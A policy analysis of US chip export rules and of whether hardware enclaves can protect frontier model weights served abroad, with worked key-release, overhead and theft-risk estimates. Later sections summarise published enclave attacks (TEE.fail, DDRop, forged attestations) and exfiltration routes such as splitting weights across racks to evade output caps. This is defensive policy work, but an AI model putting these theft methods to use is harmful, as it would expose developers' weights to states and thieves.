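Without the Framework, Commerce's most practical tool is the individual chip licence. In countries where a licence is required, buyers must accept any conditions Commerce attaches, which can cover who receives the chips and how the buyer uses them.

A rule on chip sales to China sets detailed conditions for export licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced in January that the department would consider licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) limit a maker's shipments of a chip to China and Macau to 50 percent of its shipments to American customers. The buyer must also check its own customers and prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.

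A licence for a data center in the Gulf could likewise require the buyer to run only finished models, and only inside enclaves. Commerce could write such a condition without a new law, but it would also need a way to check compliance, which is harder.

The main weakness of this approach is its limited reach. Before November 2026, advanced AI chips needed a licence in about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so a developer could avoid a condition against training by building elsewhere. Conditions can also vary between licences, so a government that wants to please a particular host can quietly leave them out.

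### The November 2026 rule

The new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, deals with Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that this business grew because Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips but apparently could rent time on them in data centers in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia or Thailand.

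Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data center anywhere in the world that will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take more than ten years on that many chips, even at full rated speed, so the rule covers uses far smaller than frontier training. Data centers that share work count as one, which should prevent a customer from splitting a large job among small sites.

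The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if a data center in Abu Dhabi starts renting to Chinese customers above the limit, its owner or operator needs permission for the change of use. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that American operators are not exempt. Data centers that already provide large amounts of computing to such customers have 90 days to obtain a license.

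The rule mostly treats training and inference alike. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that it covers customers who train or provide models for companies in the restricted countries. The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks products or videos for users, provided the supplier reports the arrangement. Commerce is evidently willing to regulate computing by purpose, and a future rule could exempt inference similarly.

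As it stands, the rule would do little to keep training in the United States. The company in the Gulf example could train its model in the UAE without breaching the data center control, as long as it did not rent large amounts of computing to Chinese customers. It would still need to get its chips into the country, and Commerce issued a separate rule for the UAE in July 2026. The November rule would not then stop it from sending the weights to Humain.

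The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but it exempts recipients with American headquarters or an American parent if their suppliers file monthly reports. The exemption makes sense as a measure against smuggling, but it is a problem for keeping frontier training in the United States. American companies do most of that training, and because they are exempt, Commerce has no licence in these five countries to which it could attach a condition.

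### Does Commerce have the power?

The November rule may not survive a legal challenge in its current form. WilmerHale points out that the bureau used to advise cloud companies that export controls did not cover providing computing power, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. The bureau now claims authority over at least some of these services. It also maintains that a rule from October 2023 already prohibited some rentals of computing power, a claim that surprised many of the companies involved.

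Congress could settle the question by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled technology through the cloud. The House passed it in January 2026, but it stalled in the Senate. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had lobbied for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. If the Senate doesn't act before the new Congress takes office in January 2027, supporters will have to start again.

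The bill would not create the split even if it passed, because it concerns foreign customers using American technology remotely, and an American developer training its own model in Abu Dhabi is not a foreign customer. The bill could support a rule against renting out chips to train foreign companies' frontier models. That would restore part of what the Framework's warning sign was meant to do, with a firmer legal basis.

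### A tax on building abroad

On November 20, 2026, the day after the new rule took effect, President Trump threatened a much blunter measure, "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build AI data centers abroad, according to the Associated Press' *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*. He argued that China would otherwise take the data centers. He did not explain how he would enforce the policy and said he had not yet told his own officials about it.

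Trump sometimes spoke as if he would forbid foreign data centers, but Business Today's *‘Tremendous tax’* also quotes him saying that companies could go ahead if they paid. He did not say whether existing sites would be liable. As of November 22, IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026) found that he had not specified a tax rate, a timetable or the legal power he would use. Only Congress can impose taxes, and Democrats won both chambers in the November elections.

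The tax, as Trump threatened it, doesn't distinguish between training and serving. A company would pay it on a small site in Riyadh that serves a model as well as on a cluster that trains the next frontier model. The tax would probably hurt serving more, because a developer can often avoid it by moving a training run to Texas but can't move a site that serves customers under a data-residency law. The developer would have to pay the tax or give up those customers, possibly to a Chinese competitor. Congress could tax only training clusters, but it would first have to define training.

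Any rule that keeps training in the United States also requires sites for data centers there. Trump urged communities to welcome data centers and demand money from the developers, but by the day he spoke, voters had backed limits on them in 53 of the 54 local ballot measures decided, according to IBTimes UK. Tom's Hardware's *Trump wants to ban US companies from building overseas data centers* counts more than 500 moratoriums across the country. On November 19, the Senate passed a bill to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines, but the House has not yet approved it. If it becomes law, it may do more to keep training in the United States than a tax would, because it would reduce developers' main reason for leaving.

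## How an enclave serves a model on foreign soil

Unlike the Diffusion Framework, the split would let a company like Humain hold frontier weights. That makes sense only if Humain can store the weights, start the servers and carry all the messages without getting a copy it can use.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, sets out a reference design for serving a model inside an enclave. The design assumes that the model owner, the customer with private data and the service provider that runs the machines do not trust one another. It also assumes that an attacker may control everything outside the enclave, including the host computer, the network and the storage. The paper does not describe a running service, and *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open system for confidential serving, calls the design "high-level".

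Suppose an American developer wants to serve a model from a data center that Humain owns and runs in Riyadh. The model has two trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, so the weights take up one terabyte. The developer keeps its key server, the machine that holds the decryption keys, in Virginia.

### Preparing and shipping the weights

The developer encrypts the weights in the United States, normally with two keys. A data key encrypts the weights, and a second key encrypts the data key. The second key never leaves the key server, so the developer can safely send the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key to Riyadh together. At 10 gigabits per second, the transfer takes about 13 minutes.

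Humain can see the file's size and when it arrived. It can delete the file, copy it or give it to the Saudi government, but nobody can run the model without the data key. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes an encrypted model as "inert" until it reaches a verified enclave. Anyone who later obtained the key or broke the encryption could read a copy.

The developer also needs a program to run inside the enclave. This program loads whatever model it receives, so it contains no secrets and Humain can read its code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want every party to be able to audit it, because the developer needs to know that it won't leak weights and the customer that it won't leak prompts.

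Whoever compiles the program could add something that an audit of the source code would miss. The design's preferred remedy is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical program. The build also produces measurements, which are hashes (short fingerprints) that change if anyone alters the program. The developer tells the key server which measurements to accept.

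### Starting the server and releasing the key

Humain's staff start the server in Riyadh. Its processor needs a confidential mode, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, which creates a virtual machine whose memory the host's operating system can't read. The hardware measures the software as it loads.

Humain could run an altered program at this point, but the program's measurements wouldn't match the expected ones, so the key server would not release the key. Humain could also start the correct program in debug mode, which would let Humain inspect the enclave's memory. The key server must therefore also withhold the key from any enclave running in debug mode.

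Once the correct program is running, it creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. It then gets the data key as follows:

1. The hardware signs an attestation containing the measurements and the temporary public key.
2. The enclave sends the attestation and the encrypted data key to Virginia.
3. The key server checks the signatures and compares the measurements with its approved list.
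4. The key server decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the temporary public key and sends it back.

All these messages pass through Humain's computers. Humain can read the attestation, which isn't secret, and it can delay or block any message. It can't open the reply, because only the enclave has the temporary private key. Resending an old attestation wouldn't help Humain, because opening the reply would still require a private key it never had.

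The developer also has to verify the AI chips. Nvidia puts a private signing key into each chip during manufacturing. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains that the company's attestation service checks signed reports from the chip and the processor against known good values. The developer is therefore trusting Nvidia, and either Intel or AMD, to keep their signing keys secret and to have built hardware that reports accurately.

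### Where to keep the key

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places for the key server. The most convenient is the key service of the cloud company that hosts the model. This is a poor choice if the developer distrusts the host, because the host has physical access to the keys. Anyone who took over the developer's administrator account could also edit the access policy and decrypt the weights.

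A key server on the developer's own machine, as in the Virginia example, avoids both problems. But building the server securely and making it check attestations correctly is hard, and the developer also has to protect a connection that crosses the internet.

The third place is inside the serving enclave, so the key never leaves it. RAND's guidance for its two highest security levels calls for keys that an enclave generates and stores. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret this as making the third option effectively mandatory at those levels.

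If the developer follows that advice at a foreign site such as Riyadh and puts the key server inside the enclave there, it no longer has to worry about a break-in at its own key server, but it also can't step in from Virginia to refuse a key. Running the key server in a separate enclave in Virginia might protect against break-ins and still let the developer refuse keys, though this is not one of the three options.

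For especially risky models, the design suggests keeping the key server offline except when an enclave needs to load the weights. It also recommends logging every use of the key. These measures would make theft harder, but a server in Riyadh that crashed at night might stay down until someone in Virginia connected the key server.

### Answering a request

The enclave uses the data key to decrypt the weights, then loads them onto the chips. Humain can still measure the server's power use and temperature. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that confidential mode limits the server's remote management system to basic information about the chip's health. Confidential mode also turns off the hardware debugging port and the performance counters, which could reveal what the chip is doing.

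Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to handle a customer's request. In the simpler one, the service provider decrypts the request and passes it to the enclave. The weights remain protected, but Humain can read every prompt and answer. In the other, the customer checks the enclave's attestation and encrypts the request so that only the enclave can open it. Humain then sees the source, size and arrival time of the encrypted messages.

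The simpler version is enough to prevent theft of the weights. A host state might prefer it, because its police could order Humain to hand over a suspect's conversations. Many foreign customers would want the encrypted version, and they might also want proof that the enclave doesn't send their prompts to the American developer. That restriction would make misuse harder to investigate, because the developer could only look for it inside the enclave.

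### Withdrawing the key

Nvidia says attestation is typically a one-time event at startup. After that, the enclave has the data key and the decrypted weights. If the developer changes the policy on its key server the next day, the enclave in Riyadh can keep serving the model. The change only prevents it from loading the weights again after a restart.

The developer could solve this by writing an expiry time into the enclave program. For example, the program could request permission from Virginia every hour and erase the weights if it received no reply. A broken cable would then shut down the Riyadh service within an hour. An order from Washington would do the same, and that may make the service less attractive to a government worried about depending on the United States.

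Pattern Labs and Anthropic mainly discuss withdrawal as a way to retire old software. If researchers find a flaw in an enclave program, the developer has to remove it from the approved list at once. Otherwise an attacker could start the flawed version, obtain the key with a genuine attestation and then exploit the flaw. They call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack.

Humain can end the service at any time by switching off the power or the network. Nvidia's protections don't cover this, but Nertney and Mandakolathur write that shutting down the virtual machine or resetting the chip destroys the keys that protect its memory. Humain would be left with the encrypted file it had before.

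The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote, says the aim is to ensure that reading an enclave is "not an economically or logically viable attack". That standard may be enough against an ordinary cloud company, but a government might spend far more to get a frontier model. Nvidia does not intend its confidential mode to stop sophisticated physical attacks.

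### From one chip to a rack

The main processor starts the enclave, but the model runs on separate AI chips, so the protection has to extend to those chips and to the connections between them.

Nvidia's method uses one enclave on the processor and another on the AI chip. The two agree on a shared key and encrypt all data that passes between them. The chip can't read the processor's protected memory directly, so the software puts encrypted data in an unprotected area called a bounce buffer, and the chip collects it from there. Anyone on the host who looks in the buffer will find only encrypted data. A newer standard, TDISP, lets the chip access the protected memory directly, which is faster, but both the processor and the chip have to support it.

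Older accelerators without a confidential mode can still attach to a protected processor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this setup isn't fully secure, partly because data travels to the accelerator unencrypted.

A frontier model needs several AI chips at once. Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so the one-terabyte model needs at least six, before counting the memory needed to process users' requests. The chips continually pass partial results to each other over Nvidia's fast links, called NVLink. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the security of these links out of their design, so the developer has to rely on the security Nvidia provides.

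| Nvidia system | AI chips in one enclave | Links between the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200), single-chip mode | 1 | None |
| Hopper, eight-chip mode | 8 | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell eight-chip servers (HGX B200, B300) | Up to 8 | Encrypted |
| Blackwell racks with Grace processors | No full enclave | Not applicable |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | 72 | Encrypted |

Nvidia left NVLink unencrypted in Hopper's eight-chip mode to improve performance. Blackwell has dedicated circuits for the encryption, but the software came later. A user on Nvidia's developer forum couldn't get the links to work in a protected eight-chip machine and learned that support would come in a later release (*How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*). The user later confirmed that driver version 590 worked.

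Nvidia says its 72-chip Blackwell racks underpin many of the largest AI deployments, but they use its Grace processor, which lacks confidential computing according to Nvidia's account of the Rubin platform. According to a reply in *Does the Grace CPU support Arm CCA?*, Nvidia fixed the processor's design before Arm, whose technology it uses, had finished its standard for confidential computing. A foreign site with these racks could serve a frontier model, but not from the kind of enclave the split requires.

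The successor to these racks, the Vera Rubin NVL72, puts 72 AI chips and 36 processors in a single enclave and encrypts the links among them. A model with ten trillion parameters at half a byte each would take up 5 terabytes. That is far more than the roughly 1.5 terabytes of memory in an eight-chip B200 server, but it would fit in the 20.7 terabytes on a Rubin rack's AI chips. Nvidia describes the rack as ["now in full production"].

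Nvidia already markets the technology to AI developers for this purpose. Its Confidential Bare Metal product lets a developer control and verify dedicated machines while keeping the company that owns the infrastructure outside the enclave. Nvidia also reports that SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, and Dell use confidential computing on Blackwell chips to protect model weights on customers' premises. This arrangement resembles the Riyadh example, though a corporate customer is probably less dangerous than a state with its own intelligence service.

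### How much slower is it?

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares how models perform on the same machine with protection on and off. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in showing that protection reduces performance only slightly, but they also report configurations that perform badly. They did not test whether the protection was secure. Nvidia published its own benchmark on the newer B300.

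| Model and hardware | Requests at once | Input and output tokens | Throughput lost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), 4 B200s | 32 | 1,024 in, 2,048 out | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 8 B200s | 32 | 1,024 in, 2,048 out | 2.8–3.6% | Asad and Grunseid |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 8 B200s | 32 | 1,024 in, 256 out | 14.4% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Qwen3.5-397B, 8 B200s | 32 | 32,000 in, 256 out | 1.9% | Asad and Grunseid |
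| Qwen3.5-397B, HGX B300 server | 4–256 | 1,024 or 8,192 in, 1,024 out | 1.0–7.5% | Nvidia |
| Qwen3-8B, 1 B200, standard software | 64 | Not stated | 38.9% | Asad and Grunseid |

The large loss in the last row comes mostly from software. In protected mode, the processor has to wait for each new token to be copied back from the chip before preparing the next step, so the chip sits idle. Asad and Grunseid moved this copying to a separate worker, which reduced the loss on a single chip to under 1 percent for most workloads.

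Each instruction the processor sends to the chip also takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one test, the software sent about 185 instructions for every token it generated, which added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.51. Bundling the instructions removes most of this delay. Serving more requests at once also helps, because one set of instructions then produces tokens for many users. *EnclaveX* (2026) finds the same pattern on Nvidia's H200, where overhead is highest for small batches and short inputs.

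When a model runs on several chips, encrypting the links between them causes a slowdown that software can't remove. It occurs mainly while the model reads the prompt, when the chips exchange a lot of data, so the added delay per token is smaller for long answers. Using fewer chips also reduces the slowdown. Four B200s served MiniMax-M2.7 at 94 percent of the speed of eight, and encryption slowed them about half as much.

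An operator would have to buy about three extra chips for every hundred to make up for a 3 percent loss, and about 64 to make up for a 39 percent loss. Three extra chips per hundred is a small cost for access to the Saudi market, but 64 could wipe out any saving from cheap Gulf power.

Loading the model is much slower in protected mode but happens rarely. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.5 gigabytes per second from processor to chip, against 51.6 without protection. If eight chips each load an eighth of the one-terabyte model at the same time, loading takes about 36 seconds instead of 2.4. A site that keeps switching models would face this delay at every switch. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites an earlier study in which unprotected machines swapped models faster.

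These tests use one server at a time. Large services may use one group of machines to read prompts and another to write answers, which requires moving a lot of data between them. On Blackwell, protected mode blocks the direct path from an AI chip's memory to the network. Asad and Grunseid expect this to make such a service harder to run but did not measure the effect.

### Could enclaves protect training too?

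Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave training out of their design, but mention it as an option for models so sensitive that even the developer's staff shouldn't have access to the weights.

Protected training is already practical on a single machine. Asad and Grunseid trained a 41-billion-parameter model on eight B200s, and each step took 13 percent longer with protection on. At that rate, a 90-day run would take 102 days. The slowdown was 24 percent with 8-bit arithmetic, because the chips finished their calculations sooner and spent a larger share of each step exchanging encrypted data.

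Frontier training needs thousands of chips. Nvidia estimates that training a ten-trillion-parameter model on 100 trillion tokens in a month would take 16,000 Rubin chips, which would fill about 222 racks. Each rack could be one enclave, but the racks would have to exchange updates constantly, and every enclave would need a way to verify the others.

Blackwell is badly suited to this because its protected mode blocks the direct path to the network. Data has to go through the main processor instead, at about 10 gigabytes per second for each AI chip. A Rubin rack has 20 times as much network bandwidth per chip. Asad and Grunseid expect TDISP to restore the direct path once both the AI chip and the network card support it. Nvidia lists TDISP as a feature of the Rubin rack, which it presents as suitable for confidential training.

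Saving checkpoints should be manageable. A training checkpoint records the model's weights and the state of the optimizer, the software that adjusts them. At an assumed 14 bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of the ten-trillion-parameter model would be 140 terabytes, or 8.75 gigabytes for each of the 16,000 chips. Even at Blackwell's 10 gigabytes per second, each chip could send its share in about a second. Managing the keys is harder, because a replacement machine must be able to decrypt checkpoints saved by the machine that failed.

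Code changes are a bigger problem. A serving program can stay the same for months and work with many models, whereas engineers may change training code several times a day. Each change produces new measurements, which the key server has to approve. If the developer only wants to keep Humain out, it can approve its own engineers' builds automatically. If it also wants to guard against a dishonest engineer, someone has to review each change, which would slow work down.

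Protected mode also turns off many of the tools engineers use to find faults. Nvidia offers a development mode that restores the performance counters, so a developer could test its code on machines in the United States first. But some faults appear only at full scale, and engineers would have to diagnose those from whatever logs the training program sends back.

Generating rollouts for reinforcement learning would need little new technology. If the enclave in Riyadh downloaded a new one-terabyte set of weights from Virginia every hour, the transfer would need only about 2.2 gigabits per second of bandwidth. The developer could use the enclaves that already serve the model, unless the rules forbade it and someone could check that it complied.

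If Rubin racks work as Nvidia claims, the technical case for training in the United States and serving abroad becomes weaker, because Humain would learn little more from a protected training run than from a protected serving site. Supporters of the split would also have to explain why they trust enclaves in Riyadh with a frontier model's finished weights but not with unfinished ones.

They answer that a theft from a training site would still be worse than one from a serving site, and that a training enclave's software is more complicated and changes more often, which gives attackers more chances. An enclave also can't stop Saudi officials from seizing the site.

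For now this answer is persuasive, because protected training has been measured on at most eight chips. But much of it depends on engineering problems that Nvidia is trying to solve. If a developer completes a protected run across hundreds of racks with modest overhead, the case for keeping training in the United States will rest mainly on control of the chips, first access to new capabilities and the damage from losing a large cluster.

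## What the weight copies abroad still expose

### Counting the copies

A developer that serves a model from one foreign data center may put thousands of copies of the weights there. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a model with one trillion parameters take up one terabyte. That parameter count is within the range Pattern Labs and Anthropic gave in 2025 for the largest models, which was hundreds of billions to a few trillion.

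A rack of 72 AI chips with 288 gigabytes each has about 20.7 terabytes of memory. To answer requests on its own, the rack needs at least one complete copy of the weights, and the developer would probably load more. Eight chips have 2.3 terabytes, enough to hold the model and leave 1.3 terabytes for users' requests. At eight chips per copy, the rack could run nine copies at once.

A site with 1,000 such racks would therefore hold 1,000 to 9,000 copies in memory, plus the encrypted files in storage. Ten such sites would hold 10,000 to 90,000 copies in memory.

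### Why the copies fail together

If each copy has an independent chance p of being stolen in a given year, the chance that at least one of n copies is stolen that year is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.1 percent, that chance is 63 percent for 1,000 copies and more than 99.9 percent for 9,000. Risks this high are a strong reason not to serve a valuable model abroad.

The formula is misleading here because the copies aren't independent. The racks at a site will usually have the same chips, enclave program and operator, so an attack will probably work on all 1,000 racks or none. If there is a 5 percent chance each year that somebody finds a usable flaw in the design, the annual risk from such a flaw is at most 5 percent, whether the site holds 1,000 copies or 9,000.

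The same formula can also understate the risk. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of theft, the formula gives a risk of only 0.1 percent for 1,000 copies, a fiftieth of the risk from the shared flaw.

A better estimate is the chance of a flaw multiplied by the chance that someone with access to the machines exploits it. In this invented example, each operator independently has a 20 percent chance of exploiting an existing flaw.

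| Operators | Yearly chance of losing the weights |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1.8% |
| 5 | 3.4% |
| 10 | 4.5% |

The number of racks doesn't enter into the calculation, but the number of operators does.

Adding a second hardware design wouldn't necessarily help, because a thief needs only one copy. If half the sites use Intel processors, half use AMD, and each design has an independent 5 percent chance of a flaw, the chance that at least one is flawed rises to 9.75 percent. Two designs reduce the risk only if the thief has to break both to reach the same copy. Separate encryption keys have a similar limitation, since a thief with the Riyadh key can't open the Abu Dhabi file but doesn't need to, because both files contain the same model.

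In practice, there are few designs to choose from. Nvidia's B200 and B300 servers rely on either AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX, so sites in a dozen countries could depend on two processor designs and three companies' signing keys.

### How quickly a model could leave

| Link speed | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
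| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 100 gigabits per second | 80 seconds |

Caps on outgoing data, which the Diffusion Framework required, help against an outside hacker who takes over the program in an enclave. A cap of 200 kilobytes per second is enough for a rack to serve text to 1,000 people, but stealing a terabyte from one rack would take 58 days, during which somebody might notice the theft.

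But every rack has the same weights, so a hacker who controlled all 1,000 could send a different thousandth of the file from each and finish in about 83 minutes without exceeding any rack's cap. The developer would need to examine what the site sends as well as how much.

Caps on outbound data do almost nothing against the operator. Humain would control the network outside the enclave, and its staff could carry a disk out of the building. It would already have the encrypted file and would lack only the data key, which is typically 32 bytes long. Any cap high enough to let a site send answers would also let out 32 bytes.

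### Ways around the enclave

Attackers can reach the model in some ways that don't require breaking an enclave, and most of these exist wherever the developer serves the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of insecure backups, which can defeat an enclave's protection by leaving another copy of the weights outside it.

| Route | When serving only from the United States | What serving abroad adds |
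|---|---|---|
| Insecure backups | Exists | Little, if only encrypted files go abroad |
| Break-in at the key server | Exists if the developer encrypts its weights | The server must answer foreign machines, or sit inside a foreign enclave |
| Dishonest staff at the developer | Exists | Someone who approves a leaky enclave program could expose the weights to every operator |
| Training an imitator on the model's outputs | Exists | The operator may be able to record every customer's conversations |

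The last route exposes the most under the simpler serving design, in which the operator decrypts customers' requests. A rack that serves 1,000 people at once, at 50 tokens per second each, generates about 4.3 billion tokens a day. Humain could train a model on those tokens to imitate the developer's without opening an account, so the developer couldn't detect the copying by looking for suspicious customers.

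Encrypting requests all the way to the enclave should prevent this, but it can fail. Muhammad Usama Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, led a test of seven ways to tie an attestation to a customer's connection. None prevented an attack in which the customer verifies a genuine enclave but sends its data to a different machine, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*. Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp is among the affected systems.

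### Attacks on the hardware

Enclaves are weakest against people who can open the server. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published four cheap physical attacks on Intel and AMD enclaves. All four use an interposer, a small device that sits between the processor and a memory module.

KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham announced the first attack, Battering RAM, in 2025. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue developed WireTap (SecurityWeek, *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*). Some of them then extended the method to newer servers in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). The latest attack appears in *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026).

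| Attack | Equipment cost | Access needed | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Limited physical access to the motherboard | Sensitive data from protected Intel and AMD servers |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Physical access | The attestation key from Intel's SGX, an older enclave design |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Physical access and control of the operating system | Attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines, and signing keys from a program in an AMD enclave |
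| DDRop | Under $200 | Brief physical access and control of the server's software | Full control of an Intel TDX enclave, including forged attestations; less on AMD |

Chuang and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand parts. They say earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The attacks are also quick. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, says TEE.fail takes three minutes, and De Meulemeester and colleagues say their device takes minutes to install.

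The forged attestation is the most serious result for model weights. If Humain could forge one, the key server in Virginia might send the data key to an unprotected machine. Humain could then decrypt the weight file it already had, without touching the AI chips.

Chuang and colleagues came close to demonstrating this. They ran AI programs outside any enclave and passed Nvidia's attestation check by using an attestation from a different computer. They tested applications built with one software toolkit, dstack, so a developer with a stricter key server might have caught them. None of the four teams reports stealing a frontier model.

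The DDRop team forged its attestations by overwriting the launch measurement. The team also read a victim's memory and switched the victim into debug mode, but showed these two results only under TDX's default settings, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). Stricter settings might therefore block part of the attack.

### What Intel and AMD say

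Intel and AMD both say their enclaves aren't meant to stop physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that such attacks remain outside the scope of the company's protection, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD also declined to act on a report from some of the Battering RAM researchers. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that both companies repeated the argument after DDRop.

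Both attacks would be hard for chipmakers to fix, even if they wanted to. TEE.fail works because the processor always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way, so an observer can recognise repeated values. DDRop instead exploits the processor's inability to tell whether the data it reads is up to date.

Intel's older enclaves for personal computers offered stronger protection, but for only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel gave up some of that protection to cover as much as a terabyte on servers. It told Chuang and colleagues that it can't correct the encryption on existing processors with an update. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

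The published attacks target Intel and AMD processors. Nvidia's Rubin racks use the company's own Vera processor, and these results don't show whether it would withstand such attacks better.

### Attacks that need no physical access

Some recent attacks require only control of the server's software, which any operator has. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* covers Fabricked, which exploits the way AMD's processors route data internally during startup. The attack worked every time, giving the researchers full access to an enclave's memory and letting them forge attestations. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes another attack through the same internal connections, with similar results.

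Manufacturers can often fix flaws like these, and AMD has issued updates for many of them. A key server can then refuse any machine that hasn't installed the update. This works only if the machine reports its version truthfully, and machines with one generation of AMD chips may not. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret from AMD's Milan processors, the first to support SEV-SNP. An attacker with this secret can forge an attestation for any version, including one that contains the fix.

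AMD replied that it didn't need to act, because the attack starts from a flaw it had already disclosed. A developer could protect itself by refusing keys to all Milan machines, but only if it knew about the problem. At AMD's request, Shen and Qin kept the first part of their attack secret from January to May 2026 while the company prepared its response, and a government that found a similar flaw would have no reason to tell anyone.

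### When the operator answers to a foreign state

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's enclaves, explains that their users still have to trust AMD, as well as whoever physically hosts the machine not to attack the hardware. In most clouds, the company that hosts the machine also runs its software, so users who don't trust the company to run the software still have to trust it not to attack the hardware.

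This is a reasonable bargain when Microsoft serves OpenAI's models in Virginia. If Microsoft opened its servers to steal the weights, it would break its contract and probably the law, and it has an enormous business to lose. In Riyadh, the people trusted not to open the servers work for Humain, a state-backed company. If the Saudi government wanted the weights, it could order them to open the servers and keep it secret.

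These attacks are difficult for most people because they require physical access, which an operator has from the first day. The operator also controls the software, chooses when to take a server out of service and can practise on identical machines. KU Leuven says Battering RAM leaves no trace and could be carried out by maintenance staff or through large-scale government surveillance. None of this shows that Humain or the Saudi government intends to steal anything, but the developer wanted an enclave so that it wouldn't have to depend on their intentions.

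Chuang and colleagues advise that users "must ensure they trust their cloud". The split between training in the United States and serving abroad inside secure enclaves was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

In the meantime, researchers are trying to prove where a machine is, because normal attestation doesn't show who has the chip. Sakurai proposes that organisations sign a certificate for each of their processors, which a key server can check in about five milliseconds. Intel offers a similar scheme for its own chips. These schemes should stop a thief from passing off a doctored server kept elsewhere as part of a guarded data center.

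It wouldn't stop the owner of the data center. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines. If Humain signed the certificates, they would prove only that the servers belonged to Humain.

The developer could instead sign certificates for servers that its own staff had inspected and sealed. It would then need guards or cameras to make sure nobody opened them afterwards, which would bring back much of the building security that the Diffusion Framework required. An American operator would make this easier, because the Saudi government would have to recruit a technician or send in the police to open the servers. The developer would notice the police, though it might not notice a recruited technician.

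Two Carnegie Endowment fellows argue in The Bulwark's *How Iran Blew Up Trump’s Gulf AI Deals* that weights become far harder to protect from theft once powerful models are on Emirati soil. They don't discuss enclaves, but the published evidence suggests that enclaves based on Intel or AMD processors would address their concern about remote hackers and curious staff better than their concern about a determined host.

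### RAND's advice

In 2024 RAND advised developers to keep all copies of a model's weights on a small number of tightly controlled and monitored systems. Serving a model from ten countries appears to do the opposite. However, one could argue that only the key server and the running enclaves should count toward that number, because an encrypted file is useless without its key.

That reply works only if the enclaves can withstand attacks by the host. RAND recommends enclaves for its two highest security levels but, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, requires them to include protection against physical attacks. Intel and AMD exclude such attacks from the threats their processors are meant to stop, so a site that uses those processors must rely on its building and guards for that protection.

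The later *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is no more permissive. In Riyadh, a developer might be able to build the isolated facility that the standard requires, but it would have to defend the site against the government that polices the city.

RAND reserves its highest security levels for models with dangerous capabilities, so its advice conflicts much more with serving frontier models abroad than with serving weaker ones.

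### Limiting the loss

Serving older models abroad would reduce what a thief could gain. At the rate of improvement that Egan cites, matching a 16-month-old model takes only a quarter of the computing used to train the original, so stealing it would save the thief only that smaller training run.

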